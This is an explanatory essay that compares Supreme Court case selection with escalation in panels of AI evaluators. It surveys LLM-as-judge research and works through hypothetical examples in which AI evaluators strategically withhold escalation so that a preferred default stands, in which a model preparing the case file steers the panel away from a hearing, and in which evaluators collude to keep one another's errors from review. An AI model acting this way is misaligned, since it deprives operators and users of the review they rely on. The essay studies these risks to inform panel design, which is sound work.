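# Strategic escalation in panels of AI evaluators: what court agenda-setting theory and evidence show

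## Two decisions in one panel: what to escalate and how to rule

Developers and researchers now routinely use AI models to check the work of other AI models. An evaluator is an AI model that judges another system's output or conduct, and a panel is a group of evaluators whose votes produce one decision. Some panels settle the easy cases at once and escalate the rest for fuller review, either by the panel itself or by a person or stronger model above it. Similarly, the nine justices of the US Supreme Court first choose which cases to hear and then decide them. Political scientists have long asked whether justices vote against hearing a case because they expect to dislike the outcome. The same question arises for AI panels, along with the practical question of how much an outsider can learn from which cases a panel escalates.

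*JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a panel handles a case. A user asks how long 20 shirts take to dry in the sun if 5 shirts take 4 hours. Two AI responses both answer 16 hours, using slightly different arithmetic. Both are wrong because shirts dry side by side, so the answer is still 4 hours. Three evaluators must say which response is better. The first prefers the second response because it is clearer. The second evaluator spots the mistake and calls a tie. The third also calls a tie, but only because it accepts the arithmetic and finds the two responses equally good. Since they disagree, the evaluators discuss the case for one round. Afterward, the first evaluator is less confident but keeps its verdict. A final judge then reads the whole exchange and rules a tie because both responses made the same error.

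Two of the three evaluators initially said "tie", so a simple majority vote would have closed the case immediately with the same verdict. Because the procedure required unanimity, the case went to an extra review, which changed only the reason for the verdict.

The example involves deciding whether the case gets further review and how to rule on its substance. To escalate a case is to vote for further review. Supreme Court justices vote on the two decisions separately. The three evaluators voted only on the substance, and a rule fixed in advance sent the case to further review because they disagreed. The distinction matters because a vote on escalation can depend on how the voter expects the ruling to go. A justice who thinks a case is important but expects to lose it has a reason to vote against reviewing it, and an evaluator with a separate escalation vote might, in principle, have the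 same reason.

### What an evaluator does, and why there are several

The technique is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) defines such a judge as a model that receives criteria or a rubric in its prompt and applies them to another model's output. It may score one response on its own, compare a response with a reference answer, or choose the better of two. Judges cost less than human graders and work faster. The same paper summarises earlier work in which strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks. However, a judge's verdict can depend on the order of the two responses, and judges tend to favour text that resembles their own. Consistency does not guarantee quality either, since two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that tracked a human panel's only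 weakly.

Researchers began using panels largely to reduce the bias of a single judge. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed a "panel of LLM evaluators" when most researchers used one large model, GPT-4, for grading. They had three smaller models from different developers (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) score every answer independently, then combined the scores by vote or average. On one set of factual questions, agreement with human graders was 0.763 for the panel and 0.627 for GPT-4, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1. The panel also cost less than a seventh as much. It was less prone to a bias the team saw in GPT-4, which ranked another version of itself second among chatbots when human voters had ranked that version fourth.

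Some of that advantage came from the prompt. When Verga and colleagues told GPT-4 not to overthink, its score rose to 0.725. On another question set, Haiku alone scored slightly higher than the panel it belonged to. The case for panels rested more on cost and evenness than on better judgment on every task.

By 2026, panels of AI evaluators were common. The German law exam benchmark *GPBam* (2026) has three open-weight models from three developers grade each essay independently on a scale from 0 to 1. It also includes control answers, such as the model solution to a different case, to test whether the graders notice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) teaches the panel as a standard method in which the majority verdict is adopted and a 3–0 result counts as high confidence, a 2–1 split as medium and a three-way split as low. But *RoPoLL* (Acharya and Pan, 2026) shows that when a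 panel averages its scores, one judge that fails in a biased way can pull the average arbitrarily far off, however large the panel.

### What sends a case up

Panels most often escalate a case because the judges disagree. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) studied 249 runs in which a coding agent had submitted a faulty engineering program, to find out how the agent's own checking had gone wrong. Three models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) read each run separately and chose labels from a list of six kinds of failure, such as tests that covered too little. If all three chose exactly the same labels, those labels were final. Otherwise, the run went to a fourth model, GPT-6 Astra, which was told not to count votes or defer to any judge and could add a label that none of the three had proposed. The three judges agreed on 104 runs, and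 the other 145 (58%) were escalated.

Each judge could also flag that it was unsure. GPT-6 Astra received the flag if the case was escalated, but the flag could not trigger escalation. Three judges who chose the same labels would still have closed the case, even if all of them had flagged that they were unsure.

Other designers look at the kind of disagreement. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, built a content moderation panel from five copies of one model, each prompted to stress a different concern: harm, context, community norms, free expression or law. Every copy voted to keep or remove a post and wrote down its reasons. If fewer than four votes matched but the written reasons were similar, the case became a candidate for human review, on the theory that the copies had read the post the same way but weighed it differently. Across 1,000 posts, this signal correlated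 with disagreement among human annotators at 0.41, a modest gain over 0.34 for the plain split in votes. A simpler measure of how far the written reasons diverged reached 0.38, which is within the margin of error. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, proposes a cruder trigger for legal compliance, calling in a human whenever the spread of scores passes a set limit, but leaves testing it to later work.

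A single evaluator's confidence can also determine which cases to escalate. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a judge gives its verdict on a factual answer if it is confident. Otherwise, it searches the web and, if still unsure, abstains and flags the case for a person. This approach fails when the judge is confident but wrong, and *JEV-as-a-Judge: Accept When Confident, Escalate When Unsure* (2026) reports enough such errors to warn against making any automated judge the sole arbiter of consequential decisions.

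*JuryProbe* (2026) addresses the opposite worry, that a panel may agree because its members all missed the same false claim. It picks out "accept" decisions with a high risk of shared error and has them checked against evidence. In *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) use a small set of cases with known answers to work out which extra judge is worth calling for each type of case. On a test of attempts to coax harmful content out of models, their method called 2.3 judges per case on average and was almost as accurate as a combination of all seven.

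Each of these triggers is a formula that the designer applies to verdicts, confidence or features of the case. None gives the evaluators a separate vote on whether to escalate a case. An evaluator can affect which cases are escalated only through the verdict it gives or the confidence it reports. In Hamdi and colleagues' procedure, for example, a judge could have kept a run from going to GPT-6 Astra only by guessing the exact labels of two other judges, whose answers it could not see.

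No published experiment appears to have had AI evaluators vote both on which cases to hear and on how to decide them. Conclusions about the justices therefore apply to AI panels only by analogy, except where a study of models supports them directly.

### Hearing a case or handing it on

"Escalate" can mean either that a panel rules on the cases it selects, as the Supreme Court does, or that it refers them to someone else.

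*CollabEval* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI system closest to the Court's arrangement. Evaluators first score a text separately. If they agree, the evaluation ends. If not, the same evaluators see one another's scores and reasons and discuss the text for up to three rounds, and a stronger model decides only the cases that remain split. The panel therefore reconsiders the cases it disagreed on and usually has the chance to settle them itself. This reconsideration did not always help. On the relevance of news summaries, the system matched human scores 49.5% of the time, compared with 47.7% for the best single model in the comparison. On their consistency, it matched human scores 48.2% of the time, compared with 55.9% for one Mistral model working alone.

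The coding study and the moderation panel are referral systems. Their members never see the case again once it has gone up.

On a panel that hears its own cases, a member who thinks ahead must predict how its colleagues will vote, and its own vote will count among theirs. On a panel that refers cases, a member must predict the decision of a reviewer it can no longer influence. The two arrangements also differ in what happens to a case that nobody escalates. When the Supreme Court declines a case, another court's decision stands. When a referring panel keeps a case, its own decision typically stands, as the unanimous labels did in the coding study. A referring panel could therefore keep control of a case by not escalating it, whereas the Court gives up the chance to decide a case it declines. This is an inference from the design, and nobody has shown that models act on it.

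### How the Supreme Court picks its cases

A party that has lost in a lower court can ask the Supreme Court for a writ of certiorari, the order by which the Court agrees to hear a case. The Court denies nearly all of these petitions. SCOTUSblog's *Petitions* puts a typical term at more than 8,000 petitions and 50 to 70 grants. The 8,000 figure may be out of date, because according to the ABA Journal, filings fell by 9% in the term that began in October 2024, when the Court heard argument in 73 cases.

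Few justices read all the petitions. Since the early 1970s, most justices have pooled their law clerks, so that one clerk summarizes each petition and recommends a decision in a memo to every justice in the pool. This saves much duplicate reading, but one clerk's slant can influence several justices at once.

The next filter is the discuss list, which Caldeira and Wright (1990), in *The Discuss List*, reconstructed from the justices' private papers. The chief justice circulates a list of petitions that merit discussion, and any justice can add to it. The Court denies the rest without discussion. In the period Caldeira and Wright studied, 20 to 30% of cases made the list in a typical term, and fewer than 150 went on to a full hearing. In the 1982 term, the associate justices put well over half the cases on the list.

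In the 1930s Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes began to circulate a list of petitions to skip, and the justices discussed everything else. The Court later replaced it with a list of petitions to discuss. Justice John Paul Stevens, whom Caldeira and Wright quote, saw only a "symbolic difference" between the two. He may be right about a court whose members read the lists attentively, but the change matters when members are busy or inattentive, because a petition that nobody notices is now denied, whereas before it would have been discussed.

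At the conference, four votes out of nine are enough to grant certiorari. This "Rule of Four" is a custom, not a statutory requirement. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts, the rule first became public in hearings on a 1925 bill that let the Court refuse most appeals. Some in Congress feared that the justices would use the new power to avoid difficult or delicate issues, so several justices testified about their existing practice to reassure them.

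The justices meet in private, and their orders ordinarily show which petitions succeeded but not who voted for them. Justia's *Stages of a Supreme Court Case* explains that a denial ends the case and leaves the lower court's decision standing. A denial sets no precedent and does not mean the justices agree with the lower court. Info Nexus's *How the U.S. Supreme Court Selects and Decides Its Cases* adds that the Court almost never gives its reasons.

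If the Court grants certiorari, all the justices normally take part in the ruling, including those who voted against hearing the case. The ruling takes a majority, and a tie leaves the earlier judgment in place (Infoplease's *Supreme Court, United States*). Four justices can therefore force a hearing and then lose the case five to four. A justice who expects this loss may vote to deny review of a case that deserves it, which is called a defensive denial.

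### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

| Supreme Court | AI panel |
|---|---|
| Petition for certiorari | An output, transcript or agent run that needs a judgment |
| One clerk's memo for many justices | One prepared case file, or a cheaper model's first assessment, for all evaluators |
| Discuss list, open to additions by any one justice | A first filter; in the study by Hamdi and colleagues, one differing judge is enough to send a case on |
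| Rule of Four | The escalation rule, such as fewer than four matching votes out of five for Wawer and Chudziak |
| Ruling by majority | A majority vote, an average score or a final judge |
| Denial leaves the decision below standing | A default outcome that the designer chooses |
| Private votes, reasons seldom given | Votes and reasons on file, if the operator keeps them |

An AI panel resembles the Supreme Court more in its sequence of steps than in its members. The justices are nine separate people, even if some think alike, but a designer can make five evaluators from one model, and they will share most of its mistakes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tried this in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, using a small model on a set of tricky comparisons. Accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with the majority of three and 48.2% with the majority of five. The title of *Nine Judges,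 Two Effective Votes* (2026) suggests that mixing models from different developers helps less than one might hope. When evaluators nearly always vote alike, a four-vote rule works much like a one-vote rule.

Justices also typically serve for life, so scholars can follow one voter across decades. An operator can retrain or replace an evaluator overnight, so last year's record of what a panel escalated may describe models no longer on it. How much that matters depends on the replacement. Yang and colleagues found that the next larger version of their small model scored 61.7% on the same comparisons, while successive releases from another developer, MiniMax, barely differed.

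AI panels are much easier to study than courts in one respect, because an operator can put the same case to the same evaluator a hundred times, varying the wording, the colleagues or the reviewer above. Nobody can ask the justices of 1982 to vote again on a petition with one fact altered. One of the stronger judges that Yang and colleagues tested changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they swapped the order of the two responses. For one of the small models that Dussert tested, reordering the questions cut agreement with the reference answers by as much as 25 percentage points. A single vote by a model is therefore poor evidence of a settled disposition, but repeated votes under controlled changes are better evidence than any historian of the Court has had.

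The default outcome may be the most consequential difference between courts and AI panels. When the Supreme Court denies a petition, another court's decision stands, usually with reasons. An AI panel may have no court below it, so the designer must decide what happens to a case the panel does not take up. In *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026), a study of panels that check database code, the panel accepts a program only if every judge approves, so the default is rejection. Sometimes the default is a programming accident. When Yang and colleagues had pairs of models debate which of two responses was better, their software recorded a vote for response A whenever it could not read a model's first answer. The software did not log how often this happened, so they could not tell how much of the apparent effect of debate was real. An evaluator gains from holding a case back only if it prefers the default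 to the likely ruling, so whoever sets the default also helps decide which cases are worth holding back.

Three views explain why a panel might not escalate a deserving case. On the strategic view, evaluators escalate a case when they expect to like the ruling and hold it back when they expect to dislike it. On the non-strategic view, evaluators fail to escalate mostly because of the criteria in their instructions, each model's implicit threshold (the level of accuracy at which it escalates half the time) and mistakes that different models share. On the collusion view, evaluators coordinate, openly or tacitly, against the purpose they were given, for example by keeping one another's errors away from review.

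## The strategic view: evaluators escalate when they expect to like the ruling

The strategic view assumes that a voter can guess the ruling and compare it with the default. Political scientists developed this reasoning for the Supreme Court and then looked for evidence of it in the justices' private papers. How well it applies to an AI panel depends on whether the panel shares a few features with the Court.

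### Working backward from the ruling

*A Rule of Four?*, a law review article on defensive denials by Palmer, Montgomery and colleagues, sets out the reasoning simply. The Court can deny a case, hear it and affirm the lower court's decision, or hear it and reverse. Each justice ranks these three outcomes. A sincere justice votes to hear the case if her favourite outcome is one of the two rulings, and to deny it otherwise. A strategic justice first works out which ruling the Court would reach, then compares that ruling with a denial. Game theorists call this backward induction, because the voter solves the last step first.

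Suppose a justice wants to reverse a decision, but would rather deny review than see the Court affirm. Voting sincerely, she would vote to hear the case. But if she counts five colleagues who will affirm, she cannot get a reversal, so she prefers to deny review. A denial leaves a decision she thinks is bad in force in one part of the country, whereas affirming it would make it the rule everywhere.

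The same reasoning applies to a panel of five AI evaluators. Suppose they moderate a website and face a new kind of post. Two votes are enough to escalate the question, and three decide the ruling, which must be "permit" or "prohibit". If the question isn't escalated, the site keeps showing such posts with a warning label, which is the default. Two evaluators rank prohibit first, the default second and permit last. The other three rank the default first, permit second and prohibit last.

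If all five evaluators vote sincerely, the two who want prohibition vote to escalate, and two votes are enough. The panel must then choose between permitting and prohibiting the posts, because keeping the warning label is no longer an option. The other three prefer permitting to prohibiting, so the panel permits the posts by three votes to two. The two who voted to escalate get the result they least wanted instead of the warning label, which they found acceptable.

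| Votes to escalate from the two | Result | For the two | For the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Permit | Worst result | Second choice |
| One | Default | Second choice | First choice |
| None | Default | Second choice | First choice |

Either of the two can prevent this by staying silent, without any agreement with the other. They also lose nothing by staying silent, since a hearing would end in "permit" whichever of them asked for it. If both reason this way, all five evaluators vote against escalation.

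All five also prefer the default to "permit", so holding the case back leaves every member of the panel better off by its own ranking. Any losers are outside the panel, such as an operator who wanted a clear rule or a user who needed one. Since no member has a reason to object, this kind of withholding would be hard to discourage from within the panel.

The example also shows why a unanimous vote against hearing a case is weak evidence that nobody was being strategic. A successful defensive denial can be unanimous, because the justices who wanted to hear the case vote with those who never did. Palmer and colleagues take the Court's unanimous denial of the vast majority of cases as a sign that defensive denials are rare. Most of those petitions surely were hopeless, but the unanimous votes don't show that all of them were.

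The three-outcome model is less helpful on aggressive escalation, in which an evaluator pushes a weak case forward because it expects to like the ruling. An evaluator that ranks the default first never gains from a hearing. One that ranks a ruling first and expects to get it would vote to escalate anyway, so its vote is sincere in the model. Calling that vote aggressive requires a separate standard for which cases deserve review, such as a court's rules or an evaluator's instructions.

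### When the ruling is uncertain

Palmer and colleagues assume that each justice can predict the ruling perfectly. They defend this by arguing that the justices' votes are very predictable, at least within particular areas of law, but it is still a strong assumption.

Suppose a voter values the ruling it wants at 1, the ruling it fears at 0, and the default at *d*, somewhere between them. If the voter thinks it has a probability *p* of getting the ruling it wants, a hearing is worth *p* on average, so it should escalate when *p* is greater than *d*. An evaluator that values the default at 0.6 should raise a case only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 60%. One that values the default at 0.1 should raise the case even if it expects to lose, as long as it thinks its chance of winning is above 10%.

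A former law clerk described to the political scientist H. W. Perry one exception that fits the arithmetic. In a death penalty case, the clerk said, a defensive denial makes no sense for a justice who opposes executions, because the denial lets the execution go ahead. In the terms used here, *d* is close to 0, so almost any chance of winning justifies a vote to hear the case.

Uncertainty can also lead both sides to hold a case back. Lazarus (2001), in *The Supreme Court's Voting Strategies*, argued that this was happening with abortion cases. By his count, four justices would strike down all but mild restrictions and four would uphold all but the harshest. Neither side could be sure of the ninth, Sandra Day O'Connor. Each side had the four votes needed to force a hearing, yet the Court declined to review South Carolina's 27 pages of abortion regulations, which a lower court had upheld. Lazarus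 called this a "balance of fear", but acknowledged that no one could know whether it caused that denial.

If one side has a probability *p* of winning, the other has 1 − *p*. The first side holds back when it values the default at more than *p*, and the second when it values the default at more than 1 − *p*. Both can hold back on the same case only if their values for the default add up to more than 1. For example, if each side values the default at 0.6, neither will raise a case in which the first side's chance of winning is between 40% and 60%. These are the closest cases, and often the ones outsiders would most like a ruling on.

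### What justices and clerks told Perry

The most direct evidence that justices think this way comes from *Strategy*, a chapter of Perry's 1991 book *Deciding to Decide*. Perry interviewed five justices, as well as clerks who had served in the terms from 1976 to 1980. His interviewees called this practice "defensive denial." All five justices acknowledged it, and the first described it before Perry had heard the term or raised the subject. That justice said he might think a state court had made a horrible decision and still not want the case, because the decision would become a precedent if the Court affirmed it.

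Another justice, who had served under both Chief Justice Earl Warren and his more conservative successor, Warren Burger, called it "a perfectly honorable standard" of behaviour. He expected his colleagues to weaken the exclusionary rule, which keeps illegally obtained evidence out of court, so he voted to deny every petition on the subject. When Perry asked whether he did this more often under Burger than under Warren, he said that of course he did, and that he remembered rarely doing it under Warren.

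That answer is probably the best single piece of evidence for the strategic view. The justice's votes on what to hear changed when his colleagues did, though his opinion of the exclusionary rule seems to have stayed the same. A vote based only on whether a case deserved review should not depend on who else is on the Court. However, the account is his own recollection, and the petitions reaching the Court may also have changed.

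The clerks' accounts were less consistent. In three of the nine justices' offices, clerks described defensive denials as normal practice in certain areas of law. Most clerks from the other six offices knew about the practice but said their own justice did not take part, yet the justices Perry interviewed from those offices admitted that they did. Perry suspected that some justices blocked whole subjects, which their clerks noticed, while others blocked particular cases, which their clerks did not think of in the same way. Several clerks also thought the practice improper, which makes the justices' admissions more believable than denials would have been.

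Clerks could also act strategically. Lazarus reports that some liberal clerks in the 1980s wrote memos recommending against review because they feared how the Court would rule. Most justices relied on one shared memo, so writing it this way could be an effective means of keeping a case from being heard. An AI model that prepares the case file for a whole panel could likewise prevent a hearing, even without a vote.

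Perry insisted that defensive denials were the exception. Justices used them most in contentious areas such as police searches and obscenity, and most of the time did not act strategically. Cordray and Cordray, in *Strategy in Supreme Court Case Selection* (2008), summarise his account as two modes of deciding. Usually a justice works through legal questions, such as whether lower courts disagree and how important the issue is. A justice who cares deeply about the result first asks whether the case can be won. Perry also found no vote trading between justices, so any strategy was individual.

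His interviews also show that the forecasts were often wrong. Early on, some conservative justices pushed cases forward and then lost them. According to Perry, this taught both wings to think harder about the likely ruling. One clerk described a justice who distrusted the Court on criminal cases in a year when it extended some rights of criminals. More recent predictions have failed too. The Bar Association of San Francisco's *Supreme Court Watch* (2015) offered a rule of thumb for cases in which the lower courts did not disagree and had not struck down a federal law. If the Court took such a case, at least four justices probably thought the decision below was wrong and expected five votes to reverse it. But in the term that had just ended, the Court affirmed the decisions in three high-profile cases of this kind.

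### What the voting records add

Interviews can show that a practice exists but not how often it changes which cases the Court hears. Researchers turned to the justices' votes to measure that. Even complete voting records do not reveal motives, as Palmer and colleagues note, so every such study has to infer strategy from voting patterns.

The most ambitious attempt is *Sophisticated Voting and Gate-Keeping in the Supreme Court* (1999), where "sophisticated" means strategic. Caldeira, Wright and Zorn built a formal model and tested it on petitions from the term that began in October 1982, including those the Court denied. They estimated each justice's preferences from past rulings in similar cases and used the estimates to predict how the whole Court would rule if it heard each case. They could then test whether a justice's vote on hearing a case varied with the predicted ruling.

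Justices voted to deny some cases that they would have preferred to reverse and to hear some that they would have preferred to affirm. The pattern held after Caldeira, Wright and Zorn accounted for the quality of the case, the political direction of the decision below and the justices' influence on one another. Their model assumed that no justice regards denial as worse than both affirming and reversing. It therefore leaves out justices who want a question settled either way, and who have no reason to make a defensive denial.

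They estimated that defensive denials kept 18 cases off the Court's calendar that term. Cordray and Cordray describe this as "at least eighteen", while Palmer and colleagues call them 18 "possible" instances, divide by the 1,891 cases in the data, and conclude that this kind of strategy occurred less than 1% of the time. Palmer and colleagues describe the 1,891 cases as the Court's whole docket, but the Supreme Court's *1982 Journal* (1983) counts 5,079 cases on the docket that term, so the data covered only part of it.

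It is more useful to compare strategic denials with the cases the Court agreed to hear. The justices have said that around 70% of petitions are obviously frivolous, and those would be denied without any strategy. The Court gave a full hearing to about 150 cases a term in this period, so 18 missing cases would equal about 12% of its output. Strategic denials can therefore be a tiny share of all denials and still noticeably change what the Court decides, as Caldeira, Wright and Zorn concluded they did.

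Other studies examined which justices consider the likely ruling when they vote on whether to hear a case. Cordray and Cordray report that, across seven terms between the 1940s and the 1980s, justices who went on to vote for reversal had voted to hear 77.7% of the cases, compared with 59.1% for justices who went on to vote to affirm. This gap does not prove that justices were forecasting the ruling, because a justice who thinks a decision is wrong may simply want to correct it.

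Justices who agree with the lower court's decision provide a better test of the strategic view. They already have the result they want in at least one part of the country, and a hearing puts it at risk. They could gain a nationwide precedent, but that is worth the risk only if they expect to win. According to Cordray and Cordray, Robert Boucher and Jeffrey Segal (1995) found that justices on the Vinson Court (1946–1953) who wished to affirm weighed their chances of winning more carefully than those who wished to reverse, and they called the Court "semistrategic". Brenner, Spaeth and Benesh (2002), in *Aggressive Grants by Affirm-Minded Justices*, looked only at justices who wanted to affirm, on the Vinson Court and the Warren Court that followed. Strategic considerations helped explain these justices' votes to hear cases, as did ordinary reasons for taking a case, such as conflict between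 lower courts.

Boucher and Segal found no systematic use of defensive denials, but this is weak evidence against the strategic view. As Walker points out in *Strategic Behavior at the Certiorari Stage of the Supreme Court*, they had only cases that the Court agreed to hear. A successful defensive denial keeps a case out of that group, so their data could show, at most, attempts that failed because four other justices voted to hear the case. Walker examined individual votes in 499 granted and denied cases from 1986 to 1993 and concluded that justices routinely acted strategically.

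Justices' private papers sometimes provide more direct evidence of motive than voting records do, because they can contain a clerk's forecast and a recommendation based on it. Udi Sommer (2010) examined Justice Harry Blackmun's files in 46 cases and, as Palmer and colleagues report, found that clerks had recommended a defensive denial in eight of them, or 17%. In Justice Thurgood Marshall's papers from the 1989 and 1990 terms, clerks frequently recommended that he vote against review because he would lose. But 46 cases is a small sample, and the justices may not have followed their clerks' recommendations.

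Cordray and Cordray compared how often pairs of justices agreed on which cases to hear with how often they agreed on how to decide them, using the cases granted in the 1983 to 1993 terms. Justices who usually ruled together also tended to vote together on what to hear. Of the 23 pairs that agreed on more than 75% of rulings, 18 were among the 26 pairs, out of 76, that agreed most often on which cases to hear. This fits the strategic view, but it would also fit if like-minded justices sincerely found the same decisions objectionable.

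Other results are harder to explain by strategy. More than a quarter of the cases that all nine justices voted to hear ended in a five-to-four ruling, so in each of those cases four justices had voted for a hearing and then lost. They may have misjudged their colleagues, or they may have thought the question needed an answer. Justice Anthony Kennedy was on the losing side less often than any other justice in the early 1990s, so he had the least to fear from a hearing, yet he cast almost the fewest votes to grant one. Blackmun lost often and was among the three justices who voted most often to hear cases. Their chances of winning were therefore not the main influence on how many cases these two wanted to hear.

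The evidence supports a limited version of the strategic view. Justices sometimes withhold votes to hear a case because they expect to lose, and this probably kept a meaningful number of cases off the calendar in at least one term. But the evidence does not support treating each vote on certiorari as an early vote on the ruling.

### Why strategy favours the default

Perry also asked about the opposite tactic. His informants had no common name for it, so he coined "aggressive grant" for a vote to take a case that is not the best candidate for review but has features that make it easier to win. Cordray and Cordray use the term more narrowly, for taking a case to affirm the lower court's decision and spread its effect. One justice gave Perry the example of *Gideon v. Wainwright*, the 1963 case that established a right to a lawyer for poor defendants. People credited Gideon's lawyer, Abe Fortas,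 with the victory, but this justice thought the Court was so ready to rule that way that a third-rate lawyer could have won.

Perry concluded that blocking a case is much easier than pushing one forward, and that strategy on the Court therefore tends to preserve the status quo, especially when the justices are closely divided. He thought this might help explain why the conservative justices of the 1970s overturned less of the Warren Court's work than many had expected.

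One justice can block a case that has exactly four votes or rescue one that has exactly three, so the number of votes needed does not by itself explain the difference. But a justice who pushes a case forward has to win twice, first getting four votes for a hearing and then five for the ruling, while a justice who blocks a case has to win only once. Similarly, in the five-evaluator example, the two who want prohibition can protect the default by themselves but need a third vote to get the ruling they want.

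Perry's own explanation has more to do with the justices' habits. They look for reasons to deny a petition, and the less ideological ones resist colleagues who seem to be manipulating the agenda. The cases that can attract four votes are therefore not always the ones a strategic justice would choose. Blocking a case is also easy. One clerk noted that the easiest way for a justice to bury a case was to leave it off the discuss list and hope nobody else mentioned it.

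Blocking has limits as well. The other justices know about the tactic, and if enough of them want a case, the Court will hear it anyway. Staying silent can also draw attention. Another clerk explained that when two moderate justices announce that they will publicly object to the Court's refusal to hear a liberal cause, people will ask why the two liberals have not joined them to provide the four votes needed to hear it.

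Preserving the default can still lead to change. According to the law professor Steve Vladeck, same-sex marriage became legal in 18 states through the Court's refusals to hear cases and in only 13 through its 2015 ruling in *Obergefell v. Hodges*. He attributes much of this to strategic voting by Chief Justice John Roberts. Roberts dissented in *Obergefell*, so he may well have wanted to uphold the state bans, expected to lose, and preferred a denial to a nationwide defeat. Even so, the denials let lower courts' decisions change the law in those 18 states, and the nationwide ruling came soon afterwards.

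If AI evaluators did vote strategically, one would expect a similar tilt on panels where escalation needs several votes and silence needs no explanation.

### What AI evaluators would need

Even if a designer gave evaluators a separate vote on escalation, the argument would apply only if each evaluator preferred some outcomes to others, predicted how the others would vote, and had a default outcome it could accept.

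A preference about the panel's ruling is different from a tendency to give certain verdicts, though the two are easily confused. In Wawer and Chudziak's moderation panel, the copy told to stress free expression might usually vote to keep a post without having any preference about what the panel decides. A strategic evaluator would also act to get the post kept when its own verdict was not enough, for instance by voting against a hearing that it expected to end in removal. Justices care what the law becomes, and an evaluator might acquire a similar preference from a prompt that tells it to protect a certain group or from training that rewards it for the panel's final decision. An evaluator told only to apply a rubric and report the answer has no obvious reason to prefer one ruling over another.

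The justices can forecast a ruling more easily than most evaluators can. The justices work together for years, and Caldeira, Wright and Zorn could estimate their likely votes from past rulings alone. In the coding study by Hamdi and colleagues, the judges could not see one another's answers. On a panel that refers its cases to an outside reviewer, an evaluator may never have seen that reviewer's earlier decisions.

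Defensive non-escalation requires colleagues who are both opposed and predictable. An evaluator whose colleagues are identical copies of itself could predict their votes by asking how it would vote, but it would usually expect them to agree with it and so have no reason to fear the ruling. Models from different developers might disagree more but be harder for one another to predict. Opposed and predictable colleagues may be most likely on AI panels whose members have openly assigned roles, such as an advocate for free expression and an advocate for safety.

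Some defaults suit only one side. Suppose a disputed post is removed by default, and the only possible rulings are to remove it or keep it. An evaluator that wants the post removed gains nothing from a hearing. One that wants it kept has nothing to lose by asking for a hearing, so it should always escalate, even if it expects to be outvoted. Both sides would hold the case back only if the evaluator that wants the post kept thought it had no chance at all.

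If the default is a compromise, such as a warning label, both sides may prefer it to the risk of losing, and then neither will ask for a ruling. A denial of certiorari is often such a compromise, because its effect is only regional. A designer who wants evaluators to escalate disputed cases might therefore do better with a default that one side strongly dislikes than with one that both sides can accept.

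## The non-strategic view: criteria, thresholds and shared errors explain most silence

A voter can leave a deserving case alone without predicting the ruling or preferring an outcome. The case may not meet the criteria for review. The voter may need more doubt than its colleagues do before it asks for help, or it may have missed the same problem they missed and see nothing to escalate. The non-strategic view therefore assumes less about AI evaluators than the strategic view does, and some of the evidence for it comes directly from AI models.

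### Most petitions fail for ordinary reasons

According to the commentary in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Code of Conduct for Justices* (2023), the Court receives about 5,000 to 6,000 petitions a year and denies roughly 97% of them without joint discussion because they have no reasonable prospect of review. The justices discuss the remaining 150 to 180. No justice put the other petitions on the discuss list, although any one justice could have.

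Strategy does not plausibly explain most of these denials, which number several thousand a year. A justice who fears a ruling needs to block a case only if it might otherwise get four votes, and most of these petitions had no chance of that. A unanimous denial can still include defensive votes.

The Court's Rule 10 lists the main reasons for taking a case, such as a conflict between lower courts on an important question of federal law. Cordray and Cordray report that about 70% of the cases granted in the 2003 to 2005 terms involved a conflict between lower courts. The Court also grants more than half of the federal government's petitions, compared with about 3% of paid petitions from other parties. A clerk can check for these features without guessing how any justice will vote.

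The criteria in Rule 10 do not determine whether a petition is granted, because the rule leaves review to the justices' discretion and two justices can disagree about how much a conflict between lower courts matters. Justice Byron White regularly pressed the Court to resolve conflicts, while Justice Stevens thought it was sometimes tolerable for different parts of the country to have different rules. Such a disagreement can split the vote on a petition even if no justice has considered who would win.

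Even if criteria predict which cases the Court hears, the justices could still be acting strategically, since a strategic justice could follow the criteria whenever they suited her. The better test is a case in which the legal reasons favour one vote and the justice's policy goals favour the other. Ryan Black and Ryan Owens studied such conflicts in 2009 and found that the legal reasons prevailed, although policy goals strongly influenced the justices' votes overall.

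In *The outcome-prediction strategy in cases denied certiorari by the U.S. Supreme Court*, Brenner, Whitmeyer and Spaeth (2007) used a computer simulation to challenge the statistical evidence behind Caldeira, Wright and Zorn's estimate of 18 defensive denials. They concluded that predicting rulings for cases the Court never heard may have produced spurious results.

They also used conditional probability to argue that the justices probably found nearly all denied petitions unacceptable for reasons unrelated to the outcome. The only likely exceptions were petitions that failed by the narrowest margins. Suppose, for illustration, that four justices sincerely want to hear a case and each independently has a 10% chance of holding back for strategic reasons. There is a 34% chance that at least one holds back, which is enough to defeat the petition. The chance that all four hold back, leaving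 it with no votes, is only 1 in 10,000, so petitions denied for strategic reasons should mostly fail narrowly.

The weak point in this illustration is that it assumes justices hold back independently of one another. Four justices who fear the same ruling may all hold back on the same petition, as both supporters of prohibition did in the moderation panel example. The argument is convincing for petitions that interest nobody, but less so for controversial ones on which a whole wing of the Court expects to lose.

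To learn about narrowly denied petitions, Brenner and colleagues studied narrowly granted ones and found only limited use of outcome prediction. They concluded that justices probably also use it little when they deny petitions. But narrowly granted petitions are an imperfect substitute, because a successful defensive denial moves a case from the granted group to the denied group. The simulation is a good reason to distrust the figure of 18, but it does not establish that the true number is close to zero. Two of the three researchers, Brenner and Whitmeyer, later argued in *Strategy on the United States Supreme Court* that the justices are substantially less strategic than many scholars believe.

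### Justices who rule alike but choose differently

Justices also differ in how readily they vote to hear cases, and these differences are fairly stable. According to Cordray and Cordray, each justice seems to have a lasting personal formula for deciding what the Court should hear, at least in terms of the number of cases.

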